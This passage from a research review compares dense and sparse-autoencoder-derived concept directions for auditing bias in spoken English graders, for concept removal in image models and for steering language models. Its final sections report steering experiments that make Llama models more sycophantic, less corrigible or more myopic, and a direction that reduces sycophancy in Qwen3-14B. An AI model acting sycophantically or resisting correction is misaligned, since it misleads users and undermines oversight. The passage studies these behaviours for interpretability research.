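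Most of the dense results in BERT Layer 2 fit this explanation. B was below 1 for "Dutch", whose speakers scored higher than the rest. It was above 1 for "Gujarati", whose speakers scored 0.45 lower, and for the younger speakers, who scored 0.17 lower. Gender is the exception, with a B of 1.11 but no gap in the examiners' marks. However, its classifier was only 51.8% accurate, so that direction may have little to do with gender. Labroo and colleagues say that the first-language directions reflect the imbalance in scores, and they warn readers to compare each sensitivity with the corresponding score gap.

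Research on other networks supports this concern. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) lists entanglement with other concepts as one of three general properties of concept activation vectors. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that patterns mix correlated concepts too.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested this with a skin-cancer classifier trained on images that never contained an artificial microscope border, so it could not have learned that concept. They audited it on sets of images in which the correlation between the border and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The network stayed the same, so the importance of the border should have been zero in every set. The importance assigned by a linear classifier rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total for all concepts, and two kinds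 of CAV also gave the border considerable importance.

The paper's own method, ICON, attributed less than 1% of the variance in the last two layers to the border. ICON analyzes all the concepts and the correct answers together and divides the variance of a layer's activations among them. If two concepts explain the same part of the variance, ICON attributes it to the one with the stronger overall connection to the layer. This prevents many false alarms, but it could also hide a real bias. If a speaking-test grader rewarded candidates for being Dutch, ICON might attribute much of the effect to proficiency.

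*Beyond Genre* (2025) used CAVs to test whether a singer's gender or language influences how music models, including Whisper, represent genre, and balanced its training sets so that genre would not confound the results. The speaking graders could be tested similarly by matching each Dutch speaker with others who received the same examiner's mark, then training the dense classifier on the matched group. If B for "Dutch" in BERT Layer 2 rose from 0.52 to near 0.92, most of the original sensitivity would have come from proficiency. If it stayed near 0.52, the autoencoder would probably have lost a real signal. Examiners' marks contain errors, so the matching would be imperfect, but it would remove most of the difference in proficiency.

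It would also help to know whether the grader favours Dutch speakers at all. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026) proposes a test that needs no concept direction. It defines a grader as relying on a shortcut when the grader's scores correlate much more strongly with a simple feature, such as the number of words spoken, than human marks do. The paper reports correlations stronger than the human marks would justify for both a text grader and an audio grader.

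This test must allow for noise in the human marks. Suppose a grader makes the best possible predictions from its input, and those predictions correlate with the marks at 0.76, as the BERT grader's do. Its scores vary less than the marks, so any feature of the input correlates more strongly with the scores than with the marks, by a factor of 1/0.76. A feature that correlates with the marks at 0.50 would correlate with the scores at 0.66, even if the grader didn't rely on it too heavily. Comparing average gaps avoids this problem, since such a grader would give Dutch speakers an average advantage of no more than about 0.82 points. A clearly larger advantage would suggest bias. Labroo and colleagues report the gap in the examiners' marks but not in the graders' scores.

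### Proficiency as a check

The existing results for the proficiency concepts allow a partial test, because a grader has to respond to proficiency. If the mapped directions were only cleaner, they should still show the score rising with proficiency.

At the Whisper hidden layer, B for "B1 or above" went from 0.88 to 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the mapped direction shows no sensitivity to proficiency. For "B2 or above", B went from 0.89 to 0.98. Yet examiners gave speakers at B1 or above 2.03 more points on average than those below, and the grader's scores correlate strongly with the examiners' marks. The grader must therefore also give the higher group higher scores on average, and by the equation above, moving from the lower group's mean activation to the higher group's must raise the score. The mapped direction for "B1 or above" misses this effect.

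The dense proficiency directions may also contain things that merely accompany proficiency, such as answer length. In the Speak & Improve data, Gao, Gales and Knill found that the number of words in an answer correlates with the human mark at 0.66. An autoencoder that separated length from the rest of proficiency might lower the sensitivity for a good reason. But training would still push the classifier to use length, since it helps predict who is above B1. Even if the classifier ignored length, the other differences between stronger and weaker speakers should still raise the score.

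So the mapping does lose real sensitivity in at least one layer. It is still unclear why "Dutch" kept only 17% of its cosine in BERT Layer 2, when "A2 or above" kept 61%, "B1 or above" kept 78%, and "B2 or above" rose by a third. The small number of Dutch speakers doesn't obviously explain the difference, because "A2 or above" fared much better with only 78 speakers below A2. We would expect the extra loss for "Dutch" if the mapping had also removed some absorbed proficiency, but also if the autoencoder reproduced proficiency well and first languages badly.

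The results at the Whisper head input are evidence against a general cleaning effect. If the mapping had removed proficiency from the "Dutch" direction there, B should have moved towards 1, but it stayed at 0.96 while the cosines of the proficiency concepts fell by 29% to 71%. Measuring the cosine between the "Dutch" and proficiency directions before and after mapping would be an easy check, since a cleaner "Dutch" direction should overlap less with proficiency. Labroo and colleagues do not report these cosines.

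### Testing with a known bias

The most direct way to decide between the two explanations is to build a grader with a bias of known size. Wei, Gales and Knill (2021), in *Analysing Bias in Spoken Language Assessment Using Concept Activation Vectors*, did this for dense directions with the same speaking test, comparing a standard grader with one they had deliberately biased. According to Labroo and colleagues, the bias concerned a first language and the method recovered it. Wei and colleagues also found that a strong bias identified from the training data matched the bias in held-out tests marked by experts. Their grader used hand-designed features and no autoencoder, so the mapped directions still need a test of this kind.

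Gender in the Whisper grader would be a good first test case. A classifier can recover it well at the head input, and the examiners' marks do not differ between men and women, so the dense direction can pick up little information about proficiency. One could add 0.25, 0.5 or 1 point to the training marks of all the women, retrain the grader each time, train a new autoencoder on its activations and measure B with both methods. If the autoencoder loses real signals, B for the mapped direction should move away from 1 more slowly than B for the dense direction as the bias grows. If both respond equally, a loss of signal would be a less convincing explanation for the results on "Dutch", at least in that layer.

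A second experiment would keep the grader fixed and change only the speakers used to find the direction, much as Rane and colleagues did with their microscope border. The groups of speakers could be chosen so that the Dutch advantage in examiners' marks is 0, 0.4 or 0.8 points. The grader would depend on first language to the same degree each time, so any change in B that followed the size of the advantage would come from proficiency absorbed into the direction. If mapped directions absorb less proficiency, B should change less for them than for dense directions.

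In the first experiment, an artificial bias that adds a full point to the women's marks would probably make gender one of the main things that vary in the grader's later layers, and an autoencoder would then reproduce it well. Only the smaller additions would test whether the method can detect a bias that has little effect on the activations.

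## Layer width, depth and the size of the autoencoder

Labroo and colleagues conclude that the loss of sensitivity depends on the layer, not the concept. They report that the loss is greatest in the narrowest layer, BERT Layer 2 with 20 dimensions, and smallest in the widest, the Whisper head input with 2,048. Their main example is "Dutch", for which B rose by 0.40 in the narrowest layer and did not change in the widest.

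These two shifts are hard to compare because the dense directions differed in how sensitive they were to begin with. At the Whisper head input, the dense direction for "Dutch" had a cosine of 0.04 with the gradient, so a complete loss of sensitivity would have moved B by only 0.04. In BERT Layer 2 the cosine was 0.48, so a much larger loss was possible.

### The share of sensitivity each layer retains

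Dividing the mapped direction's sensitivity by the dense direction's gives the share retained:

(1 − B mapped) / (1 − B dense).

Labroo and colleagues do not report this share, but it can be calculated from their values of B. The ratio for a single concept is unstable when the dense sensitivity is close to zero, so it is safer to sum the sensitivities across the three proficiency concepts before dividing. At the Whisper head input, this gives (0.05 + 0.04 + 0.05) / (0.17 + 0.08 + 0.07), or 44%. The table compares these shares with the average shift of B towards 1.

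| Layer | d | Average shift, all seven concepts | Average shift without "Dutch" | Share retained, proficiency | Share retained, "Dutch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Layer 2 | 20 | 0.083 | 0.030 | 82% | 17% |
| Whisper hidden layer | 64 | 0.057 | 0.053 | 21% | 27% |
| BERT Layer 1 | 600 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 62% | 22% |
| Whisper head input | 2,048 | 0.029 | 0.033 | 44% | 100% |

The average shift over all seven concepts falls steadily as the layers get wider, as Labroo and colleagues claim. But this order depends on including the concept "Dutch". Without it, the narrowest layer has the smallest average shift, although three of the four values are too close to rank.

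The retained shares do not follow width. BERT Layer 2 kept the most sensitivity to proficiency (82%), and the Whisper hidden layer, the next narrowest, kept the least (21%). Adding up the sizes of all seven sensitivities, including "Dutch", gives the same order, with 69% for BERT Layer 2 and 27% for the Whisper hidden layer. The variation between seeds is too large to rank the two BERT layers with confidence, but much too small to explain the gap between BERT Layer 2 and the Whisper hidden layer.

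For "Dutch", the share of sensitivity retained was between 17% and 27% in three layers with widths from 20 to 600. The only exception was the widest layer, at 100%, where the cosine was 0.04 and stayed at 0.04. The layer alone does not seem to determine the loss either, because BERT Layer 2 kept most of its sensitivity to proficiency.

### What a random direction would score

A cosine of 0.48 is less remarkable in 20 dimensions than in 2,048, because random directions line up more closely in small spaces. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in d dimensions each averages 1/d for a random direction. If we take the gradient as one of the axes, the cosine is the coordinate along that axis, so it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also uses this baseline for gradients.

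The next table gives this standard deviation for each layer and expresses two of the dense directions' cosines as multiples of it.

| Layer | d | 1/√d | "Dutch", dense | "A2 or above", dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Layer 1 | 600 | 0.041 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| BERT Layer 2 | 20 | 0.224 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Whisper head input | 2,048 | 0.022 | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| Whisper hidden layer | 64 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

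Between the two BERT layers, the cosine for "Dutch" rose from 0.09 to 0.48, but in these units it hardly changed. The normal distribution is only an approximation in 20 dimensions, but *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact distribution. Under that distribution, a random direction would have a cosine at least as large as the observed one, whether positive or negative, about 3% of the time in both layers. The apparent growth in sensitivity to "Dutch" may therefore reflect the narrowing from 600 dimensions to 20.

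The same caution applies to proficiency. Labroo and colleagues report that the BERT grader becomes more sensitive to proficiency closer to its output, and they found this again in the Speak & Improve data, where B for "B1 or above" fell from 0.77 to 0.23. As a multiple of the baseline, it fell from 5.6 to 3.4, so the comparison no longer shows growth. The direction in Layer 2 is nevertheless far from random, since a cosine of 0.77 would almost never arise by chance in 20 dimensions.

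These multiples measure how surprising an alignment is, so a small multiple does not mean a small effect. In the Whisper hidden layer, "A2 or above" is less than one standard deviation from zero, even though the grader's scores certainly depend on proficiency. Many directions in a narrow layer move the score substantially, so the fact that a concept direction does too is weak evidence of anything specific to the concept.

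The gradient is the same for every speaker only in the two deeper layers. In the two earlier ones, a ReLU lies between the activation and the score, so the gradient depends on which units are active for that speaker. Let R be the length of the average of the speakers' gradients, each first scaled to length 1. A direction's cosine with the gradient, averaged over speakers, is then at most R, and for a random direction this average has standard deviation R/√d.

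If half the speakers had one gradient and half had another perpendicular to it, R would be 0.71, and no direction could have a B below 0.29, however closely the concept was tied to the score. Part of the growth with depth could come from speakers' gradients pointing in different directions in Layer 1 and in the same direction in Layer 2. Labroo and colleagues do not report R, so the multiples for the two earlier layers are lower limits until someone measures it.

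*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) found a similar effect of depth in image classifiers. Its score is based on the share of images for which a step along the concept direction raises the probability of a class. The score moved further from its neutral value in layers closer to the output. The paper's explanation is that the rest of the network is closer to linear from those layers onward, which pushes the share towards 0 or 1. Some increase with depth therefore comes from the measurement itself.

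### Baselines from real activations

The value 1/√d assumes that every direction is equally likely, but classifiers are fitted to recorded activations, which vary much more along some directions than others. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) makes the same point about comparing pairs of activations. Cosines between random vectors already vary widely in 16 dimensions, and the activations of Transformer models such as BERT and Whisper do not follow the pattern of random vectors.

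*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured how much the choice of baseline matters, using a direction from the language model Qwen3-14B that reduces the model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This direction was the average difference in activation over 128 pairs of contrasting examples. The study drew 320 random directions by each of three methods and computed their cosines with this direction.

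Directions drawn evenly from the whole space had cosines with a standard deviation of 0.014. Drawing them only from the eight directions along which the activations vary most raised this to 0.338, close to 1/√8 (0.354). For the last set, Luo and colleagues kept the real pairs but chose at random which member of each pair counted as positive before averaging. The standard deviation was then 0.577, and a quarter of the directions had a cosine above 0.5. Using more pairs would not necessarily reduce this spread, because it depends mainly on how much of each pair's difference lies along the average difference.

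Whether the direction appeared to have a specific effect on behaviour also depended on the baseline. None of the 320 evenly drawn directions had a larger effect than the real one, but four of the directions made by randomly swapping pairs did, which meant the real direction failed a test that Luo and colleagues had fixed in advance. All four had cosines above 0.80 with the real direction, so their larger effects are weak evidence about unrelated directions. A baseline made from the data can therefore be too strict, while one drawn from the whole space can be too lenient.

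We can roughly estimate the cosines that chance would produce for the graders by splitting the speakers into two random groups and taking the difference between their mean activations. If the activations varied equally in all 20 dimensions of BERT Layer 2, the cosine between this difference and the gradient would have a standard deviation of 0.22. If a quarter of the variance lay along the gradient, which is plausible in a layer trained to predict the score, the standard deviation would be about 0.4. The dense cosine of 0.48 for "Dutch" would then be unremarkable. Classifier weights follow a different distribution from differences of means, so the graders need their own baseline.

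Tests of concept directions have long included an empirical baseline. According to *Explaining Explainability*, the original TCAV test uses a t-test to compare the concept's average score with that of directions trained on pairs of random image sets. Pfau and colleagues argue that this test underestimates how much the random scores vary. They replaced it with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the concept labels, retrains the classifier and counts how often the resulting direction scores at least as high as the real one.

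Pfau and colleagues compared the tests on concepts that should be irrelevant, such as stripes and other textures in the recognition of great white sharks. With their own sensitivity score, and before correction for multiple tests, effects were significant in 93% of cases under the t-test, 40% under the test using evenly drawn random directions, and 13% under the test using shuffled labels. It is not certain that the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks, but it is unlikely that the effects were real in 93% of cases.

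The same procedure would work for the speaking graders. One would shuffle the "Dutch" labels among the speakers, find a dense and a mapped direction for each shuffle, and compute B for both. The two methods need separate baselines because clusters of decoder columns can bias mapped directions towards them whatever the labels. If most of the shuffled mapped directions had a B well below 1, a B of 0.92 for "Dutch" could mean that the concept had no specific effect on the score.

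### Four layers from two graders

Even with a good baseline, Labroo and colleagues' data could not show that layer width causes the loss, because in both graders the deeper layer is also the narrower one. The two BERT layers retain 62% and 82% of proficiency sensitivity and the two Whisper layers retain 44% and 21%, so the share retained depends more clearly on the grader than on width. The graders also differ in their inputs and training, and four results are too few to separate the effects of width, depth, inputs and training.

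The autoencoders also differ in k/d, the ratio of the active budget to the layer width. It is 0.23 at the Whisper head input, 0.38 in the Whisper hidden layer, 0.53 in BERT Layer 1 and 0.80 in BERT Layer 2. In BERT Layer 2, where "Dutch" lost most, an autoencoder can combine up to 16 columns to rebuild a vector with only 20 coordinates. This should make accurate reconstruction easier in that layer, so poor reconstruction is somewhat less likely to be the cause of the loss.

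The amount of data per latent also varies with width. If Labroo and colleagues trained the autoencoders only on the 1,657 BULATS training speakers, there were about 21 speakers per latent in BERT Layer 2 and one speaker for every four latents at the Whisper head input. The larger autoencoder has about 25 million weights in its two matrices and could easily have learned peculiarities of individual speakers.

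The activations from three of the layers come after a ReLU, but the Whisper head input does not. A ReLU may leave some units at zero for every speaker, in which case the layer uses fewer than d dimensions. This matters most when d is only 20.

Retraining the BERT grader with 20, 64, 200 or 600 units in Layer 2 would separate the effect of width from that of depth. Each version would need its own autoencoder with the same ratios of k and m to d. If the share retained rose steadily with the number of units, width would be a likely cause. Comparing several hidden layers of equal width in one grader would isolate the effect of depth.

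### Dictionary width and active budget

Researchers auditing a finished grader cannot change its layer width d, but they choose the autoencoder's dictionary width m and active budget k. Labroo and colleagues tried several combinations of m and k for each layer but report sensitivities only for the ones they chose, so they do not show how either setting affects the mapped direction.

Research on language models has examined how the two settings affect latent stability, the chance that a latent stays active when an input is reworded. The papers call this feature sensitivity, but it does not involve the model's output. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) collected 15 short texts that activated a given latent, asked a language model to write ten more like them, and counted how many of the new texts activated it. Human judges who did not know where the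 texts came from rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. Poor imitations therefore do not explain most of the failures.

Tian and colleagues applied this test to 29 autoencoders from the Gemma Scope collection, all trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Average stability was 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 with a million. Stability also fell as dictionary width increased in seven other groups of smaller autoencoders, each group with a different design. But at a given width, autoencoders with more active latents were more stable.

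They left out latents that activated fewer than 15 times in two million tokens, and latents that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. This excluded 51% of the latents they sampled from the smallest Gemma Scope autoencoders and 79% from the largest. The decline remained when they adjusted for how often latents activate, but the results don't cover the rarest ones.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and studied rare latents, which they defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations. When they increased the dictionary width m and the budget k together, as researchers commonly do, the stability of rare latents under paraphrase fell from 0.650 to 0.585. To separate the effects of the two settings, they trained every combination of three widths and three budgets, with three seeds each.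 The table gives the average stability of rare latents at each level.

| Setting | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active budget k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary width m (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

The budget accounted for almost all of the loss. Over the same range of budgets, reconstruction error in the widest dictionary fell from 1.35 to 0.89, so choosing k by reconstruction error alone would favour the setting with the least stable rare latents.

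Huang and colleagues trace this instability to the TopK cutoff. When k is large, the values on either side of the cutoff are often almost equal. The gap between them was below 0.01 for 10% of inputs at k = 32 and for 54% at k = 128. In one example, a latent ranked 128th, just inside the cutoff, fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's meaning. Among active latents, the one-eighth closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the one-eighth furthest from it.

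The two studies tested different latents, which may explain why they appear to disagree about the budget. Tian and colleagues excluded the rarest latents, and Huang and colleagues found that common latents stayed stable. The Gemma Scope autoencoders also use a separate threshold for each latent instead of a TopK cutoff. Larger budgets can also raise measured stability by chance, because they make latents more likely to be active on any text. In Huang and colleagues' setting, latents active on one text were also active on its paraphrase 69% of the time, and on a paraphrase of an unrelated text 45% of the time.

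The disagreement about dictionary width is smaller. Tian and colleagues compared autoencoders that differed about 16-fold in width, while the factorial covered only a fourfold range. When Huang and colleagues widened an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B from 16,384 latents to 65,536 with k fixed at 64, the stability of rare latents fell slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647. Their GPT-2 results also provide limited evidence about depth at a constant layer width, because all of the model's layers have 768 dimensions. The stability of rare latents was 0.606 in layer 2, 0.793 in layer 8 and 0.721 in layer 10, with no steady trend.

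### Unstable latents and mapped directions

Unstable latents could weaken a mapped direction. Suppose a few rare latents represent a Dutch speaker's typical word choices and switch on and off depending on which words a candidate happens to use. They would be unreliable evidence of a first language, so a penalised classifier would tend to give them little weight and rely more on common, stable latents, which might represent something broader than being a Dutch speaker. The rare latents' decoder columns would then add little to the mapped direction, and the measurement would leave out any effect they had on the score.

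Instability may hardly matter. When one latent drops out, another with a similar decoder column may take its place, and a classifier that gives weight to both would produce much the same direction. The decoder map uses the same weights for every speaker, so a latent that drops out for one candidate does not change the direction. Huang and colleagues measured only whether latents stay active, not whether the ones that drop out represent concepts people would recognise.

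The settings also differ widely. In Huang and colleagues' factorial experiment, at most 4% of latents could be active at once, compared with 8–20% in the graders' autoencoders. If activity were spread evenly across the graders' latents, each would be active for more than 5% of speakers and would not count as rare. Huang and colleagues also trained their autoencoders on single tokens but tested them on averages over whole texts, a mismatch that may have lowered stability. The graders' autoencoders receive pooled vectors both in training and in use.

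One could test the connection by repeating the factorial in a single grader layer, using the autoencoders Labroo and colleagues trained while choosing their settings. For each combination of m and k, one would measure latent stability and the share of sensitivity retained. Paraphrases would be a poor test of stability, because rewriting a learner's answers could correct the mistakes the grader is supposed to mark. Instead, one could compare the latents for three of a candidate's six answers with those for the other three, which would keep the speaker the same and change only the words.

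## Tests of cleanness: image representations and steering

Labroo and colleagues measured only sensitivity, so their results do not show whether mapped directions overlap less with other concepts, or whether removing one does less harm. Zaigrajew and colleagues measured both on image models. Using nearly the same procedure, they trained a logistic regression on an autoencoder's latents and mapped its weights back with the decoder. Other researchers have looked for cleaner directions in language models by adding a direction to the activations and checking whether the model's text changes as intended.

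### Measures of overlap and damage

Zaigrajew and colleagues used three image models: CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained to match images with text, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. Each model turns an image into 768 numbers, and a small classifier trained on those numbers makes a prediction. For each model, they trained a TopK autoencoder on photographs from the web, with 24,576 latents, of which at most 64 are active for any image.

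The classifier predicts gender on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the concepts are 39 other attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. On ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs, it predicts whether a lesion is malignant, and the concepts are dark corners, hair, gel bubbles and rulers. Zaigrajew and colleagues used up to 500 images with each concept and as many without it to find its direction.

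Detection AUC is the AUROC from ranking images by how far they lie along the direction. For a mapped direction, this tests the vector in activation space rather than the classifier on the latents, so it does not measure recoverability in the sparse code.

Maximum similarity is the largest cosine between a concept's direction and that of any other concept. For 39 random directions in 768 dimensions, it would average about 0.08. The measure keeps the sign of the cosine, so opposite directions count as dissimilar even though they lie along the same line. That could matter for pairs such as "goatee" and "no beard".

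Collateral damage is how many percentage points of accuracy the classifier loses on images without the concept when the researchers remove the concept's direction. It should be zero, because those images contain nothing to remove.

Steering disparity is the share of lost accuracy that removing the direction fails to restore. It requires pairs of images that differ only in the concept, which Zaigrajew and colleagues made by adding watermarks or visual noise. The formula is

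[accuracy on clean images − accuracy on altered images after removal] / [accuracy on clean images − accuracy on altered images].

If a watermark lowers accuracy from 90% to 70%, and removing its direction brings accuracy back to 85%, the disparity is 5/20, or 0.25.

### Dense and mapped directions for faces and skin lesions

For DINOv2 on the portraits, the mapped directions did worse than the dense ones on every measure. AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.84, maximum similarity rose from 0.30 to 0.45, and damage rose from 0.35 to 0.71. The increase in similarity is well outside the margins of error (±0.05 and ±0.08, two standard errors across concepts), but the increase in damage is not.

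The table gives the results for all three models, with the dense direction first and the mapped direction second. Both come from logistic regression.

| Model and images | Detection AUC | Maximum similarity | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, faces | 0.88 → 0.84 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.35 ± 0.46 → 0.71 ± 0.84 |
| CLIP, faces | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 1.23 ± 1.30 → 0.21 ± 0.16 |
| SigLIP, faces | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.34 → 0.35 | 1.27 ± 1.82 → 0.47 ± 0.62 |
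| DINOv2, skin | 0.91 → 0.84 | 0.09 → 0.12 | 2.30 ± 2.75 → 2.86 ± 2.80 |
| CLIP, skin | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.11 → 0.17 | 4.65 ± 3.98 → 1.55 ± 2.47 |
| SigLIP, skin | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.10 → 0.17 | 1.76 ± 2.63 → 5.12 ± 3.26 |

Detection was worse in all six comparisons. Similarity was also higher in all six, though some of the increases were tiny, so the mapped directions did not overlap less with other concepts. Damage fell in three comparisons and rose in the other three, so there is no clear evidence that removing the mapped directions did less harm.

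Poor reconstruction may explain part of this. The DINOv2 autoencoder explained 85% of the variance on faces and about 70% on skin lesions, while the other two autoencoders explained 86–91%. DINOv2 was also the only model for which damage rose on both collections. But damage rose most for SigLIP on skin lesions, where the autoencoder explained 89% of the variance, so poor reconstruction can't explain all of it.

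Labroo and colleagues used a linear support vector machine (SVM) as their dense classifier. Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested dense SVMs, which did better than logistic regression on the DINOv2 portraits, with the same AUC (0.88) but a maximum similarity of only 0.17 and damage of only 0.02. Zaigrajew and colleagues did not train an SVM on the latents. Their logistic regression on the latents used an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to zero, unlike Labroo and colleagues' L2 penalty.

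Low damage can also be misleading, because removing a direction does no harm if the classifier doesn't use it, whether or not the direction represents the right concept. One method weighted each latent by how well it distinguished the concept on its own. On the DINOv2 portraits, this method caused damage of only 0.01, less than any other, but its maximum similarity was 1.00, so nearly every attribute shared its direction with another.

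### Selecting latents

Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that sparse codes are useful only if noisy latents are filtered out. Their main example is Select-and-Project, a method by Bărbălau and colleagues that combines 16 selected latents through their encoder weights. On the skin lesions with DINOv2, it caused damage of 0.72, compared with 2.30 for dense logistic regression. It also caused less damage than dense logistic regression for CLIP and SigLIP on both collections, and on the portraits its damage was 0.00 for CLIP and 0.03 for SigLIP.

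The result for DINOv2 on skin lesions is weak evidence, because the margins are ±2.03 and ±2.75 and there are only four concepts. Each concept is absent from between 230 and 479 test images, so a difference of 1.58 percentage points is about four to eight images.

The average damage of 0.72 may understate how much removing the directions changed the classifier's accuracy, because it lets gains and losses cancel. The reported margin of two standard errors is 2.03. If all the values were zero or positive, the margin couldn't exceed twice the mean, or 1.44, so some removals must have raised accuracy while others lowered it. Zaigrajew and colleagues report damage as an absolute value, but they must have taken it after averaging.

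The evidence from CLIP and SigLIP on the portraits is stronger, since it covers 39 concepts with margins of at most ±0.02. But detection was worse, with an AUC of 0.80 for CLIP and 0.84 for SigLIP, compared with 0.90 and 0.91 for dense logistic regression. A direction that captures less of a concept may also capture less of everything else.

The watermarks can test this, because the direction should restore the accuracy lost on watermarked images. Zaigrajew and colleagues overlaid the word "husky" on pictures of cats and "church" on pictures of goldfish, which misled SigLIP's classifier. The table gives the steering disparity, where lower is better.

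| Direction | "Husky" on cats | "Church" on goldfish |
|---|---|---|
| Dense logistic regression | 0.49 ± 0.27 | 0.66 ± 0.00 |
| Mapped logistic regression | 0.34 ± 0.09 | 0.73 ± 0.08 |
| Select-and-Project | 0.65 ± 0.20 | 0.66 ± 0.00 |
| Dense difference of means | 0.11 ± 0.00 | 0.19 ± 0.07 |

Neither Select-and-Project nor dense logistic regression caused collateral damage in either case, and Select-and-Project restored no more of the lost accuracy than dense logistic regression did. The mapped direction did better than the dense logistic regression direction for cats and slightly worse for goldfish. The dense difference of means, which needs no autoencoder, restored far more than any of these methods.

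Select-and-Project both selects latents and uses encoder weights, so its results don't isolate the benefit of selection. Comparing two methods that decode a difference of mean latents does isolate it, because only one of them, Sparse Activation Steering, first discards latents that are rarely active and latents that are active both with and without the concept. On the portraits, this filtering reduced damage from 16.2 to 3.7 for DINOv2, from 17.7 to 5.7 for CLIP and from 10.4 to 5.7 for SigLIP. It also reduced similarity by 0.12 to 0.17 for all three models, though detection became slightly worse.

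Selection therefore helps when the starting point is a difference of means. But that was a poor starting point for the portraits, where removing the dense difference of means lowered accuracy by 11 to 18 points. Many attributes correlate with gender, which the classifier predicts. In the training images, 99.96% of people with a moustache are men, so a difference of means for "moustache" includes much of what distinguishes men from women. Even after filtering, the loss of accuracy was several times larger than with dense logistic regression.

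### Amplifying latents before fitting a direction

To steer a language model, researchers add a multiple of a concept direction to its activations as it generates text. If the direction represents sycophancy, for example, the model should agree with its users more often. Steering and sensitivity both concern how the output changes when the activation moves along the direction, but steering takes a large step, and researchers judge the result by reading the text.

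Zhao and colleagues use latents to improve a direction without training a classifier on them. Their method, Sparse Autoencoder-Denoised Concept Vectors (SDCV), scores each latent by the absolute difference between its mean activity with and without the concept, divided by the sum of its variances in the two groups. It amplifies the highest-scoring latents, decodes the result and adds back the reconstruction error. It then fits a classifier or takes a difference of means on the resulting activations, so the direction doesn't have to be mapped back from latent space.

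Suppose a difference of means is (1, 1), where the first coordinate comes from a latent for the concept and the second from a coincidence in the data. This direction is 45 degrees away from the concept's direction, (1, 0). Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 gives (10, 1), which is only 6 degrees away. But if the wrong latent scores higher and is multiplied instead, the result is (1, 10), which is 84 degrees away. The method therefore depends on choosing the right latents.

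On Llama-3.1-8B, SDCV raised the success rate for sycophancy from 10% to 22% with a classifier, and from 18% to 24% with a difference of means. The success rate is measured as the increase over the unsteered model, which already gave sycophantic answers to 11 of the 50 test prompts. The steered model gave sycophantic answers to 16 prompts with the dense classifier direction and 22 with the SDCV classifier direction.

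Zhao and colleagues claim gains of 4 to 16 percentage points and repeat this range in the abstract of the 2026 conference version, but the smallest gain in their table is 2 points, for corrigibility with a difference of means. On Llama, SDCV did better in all 12 comparisons, with an average gain of 7.8 points.

These gains are hard to interpret because Zhao and colleagues tried so many settings. For Llama, they tried seven numbers of amplified latents and five amplification factors, which makes 35 combinations. They also tried 34 steering strengths, from 0.3 to 0.8 in steps of 0.015. If they tested every strength with every combination, SDCV had 1,190 chances to produce a good result on each concept, compared with 34 for the dense direction. They list one set of examples for finding each direction and one set of prompts for testing it, but no separate set for choosing the settings.

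A rough calculation shows how large this bias could be. For a direction that succeeds on about 16 of 50 prompts, the success rate has a standard deviation of 6.6 points from chance alone. If the settings made no real difference and their results were independent, the best of 34 would be about 2.1 standard deviations above average and the best of 1,190 about 3.3. SDCV would then appear about 8 points better by chance. The results are not independent, because all the settings use the same prompts, so the real bias should be smaller. It could still account for a good part of the average gain.

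The gains were smaller on Gemma 2 2B, where Zhao and colleagues tried only two numbers of latents. The changes ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 14, with an average gain of 2.3. SDCV did better than the dense direction in seven of the 12 comparisons, tied in four and did worse in one. The smaller gains could be due to testing fewer settings, or to Gemma being harder to steer, since the dense directions also worked less well on it.

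Another experiment suggests that the choice of latents matters. For three concepts, Zhao and colleagues amplified the latents that their score had not selected. The success rate generally fell as the amplification factor increased, although it sometimes stayed about the same. If the gains came only from trying many settings, the choice of latents should have made little difference.

### Refining a direction from 50 examples

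Scores based on activity are unreliable when there are few examples, because many latents differ between the two groups by chance. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, use text descriptions of the latents instead. Their method, SAE-RSV, starts with the dense difference of means from 50 pairs of examples and finds the latents that are more active in examples with the concept. GPT-4o-mini then classifies each of these latents as relevant or irrelevant based on its description.

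On average, GPT-4o-mini classified 7.6 latents as relevant and 104 as irrelevant. For "myopic reward", a preference for immediate gains, the relevant latents included one for urgency and limited time, and the irrelevant ones included one for government and authority. SAE-RSV then searches the rest of the dictionary for latents with descriptions similar to those of the relevant ones, and GPT-4o-mini checks these too. This added 10.4 latents on average.

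The final direction is

α₁ v − α₂ v_noise + α₃ v_useful,

where v is the difference of means, v_noise is an average of the irrelevant latents' decoder columns weighted by activity, and v_useful is the plain average of the newly found columns. The three factors set how much each part contributes.

Wang and colleagues tested five behaviours on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 50 questions each. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the behaviour.

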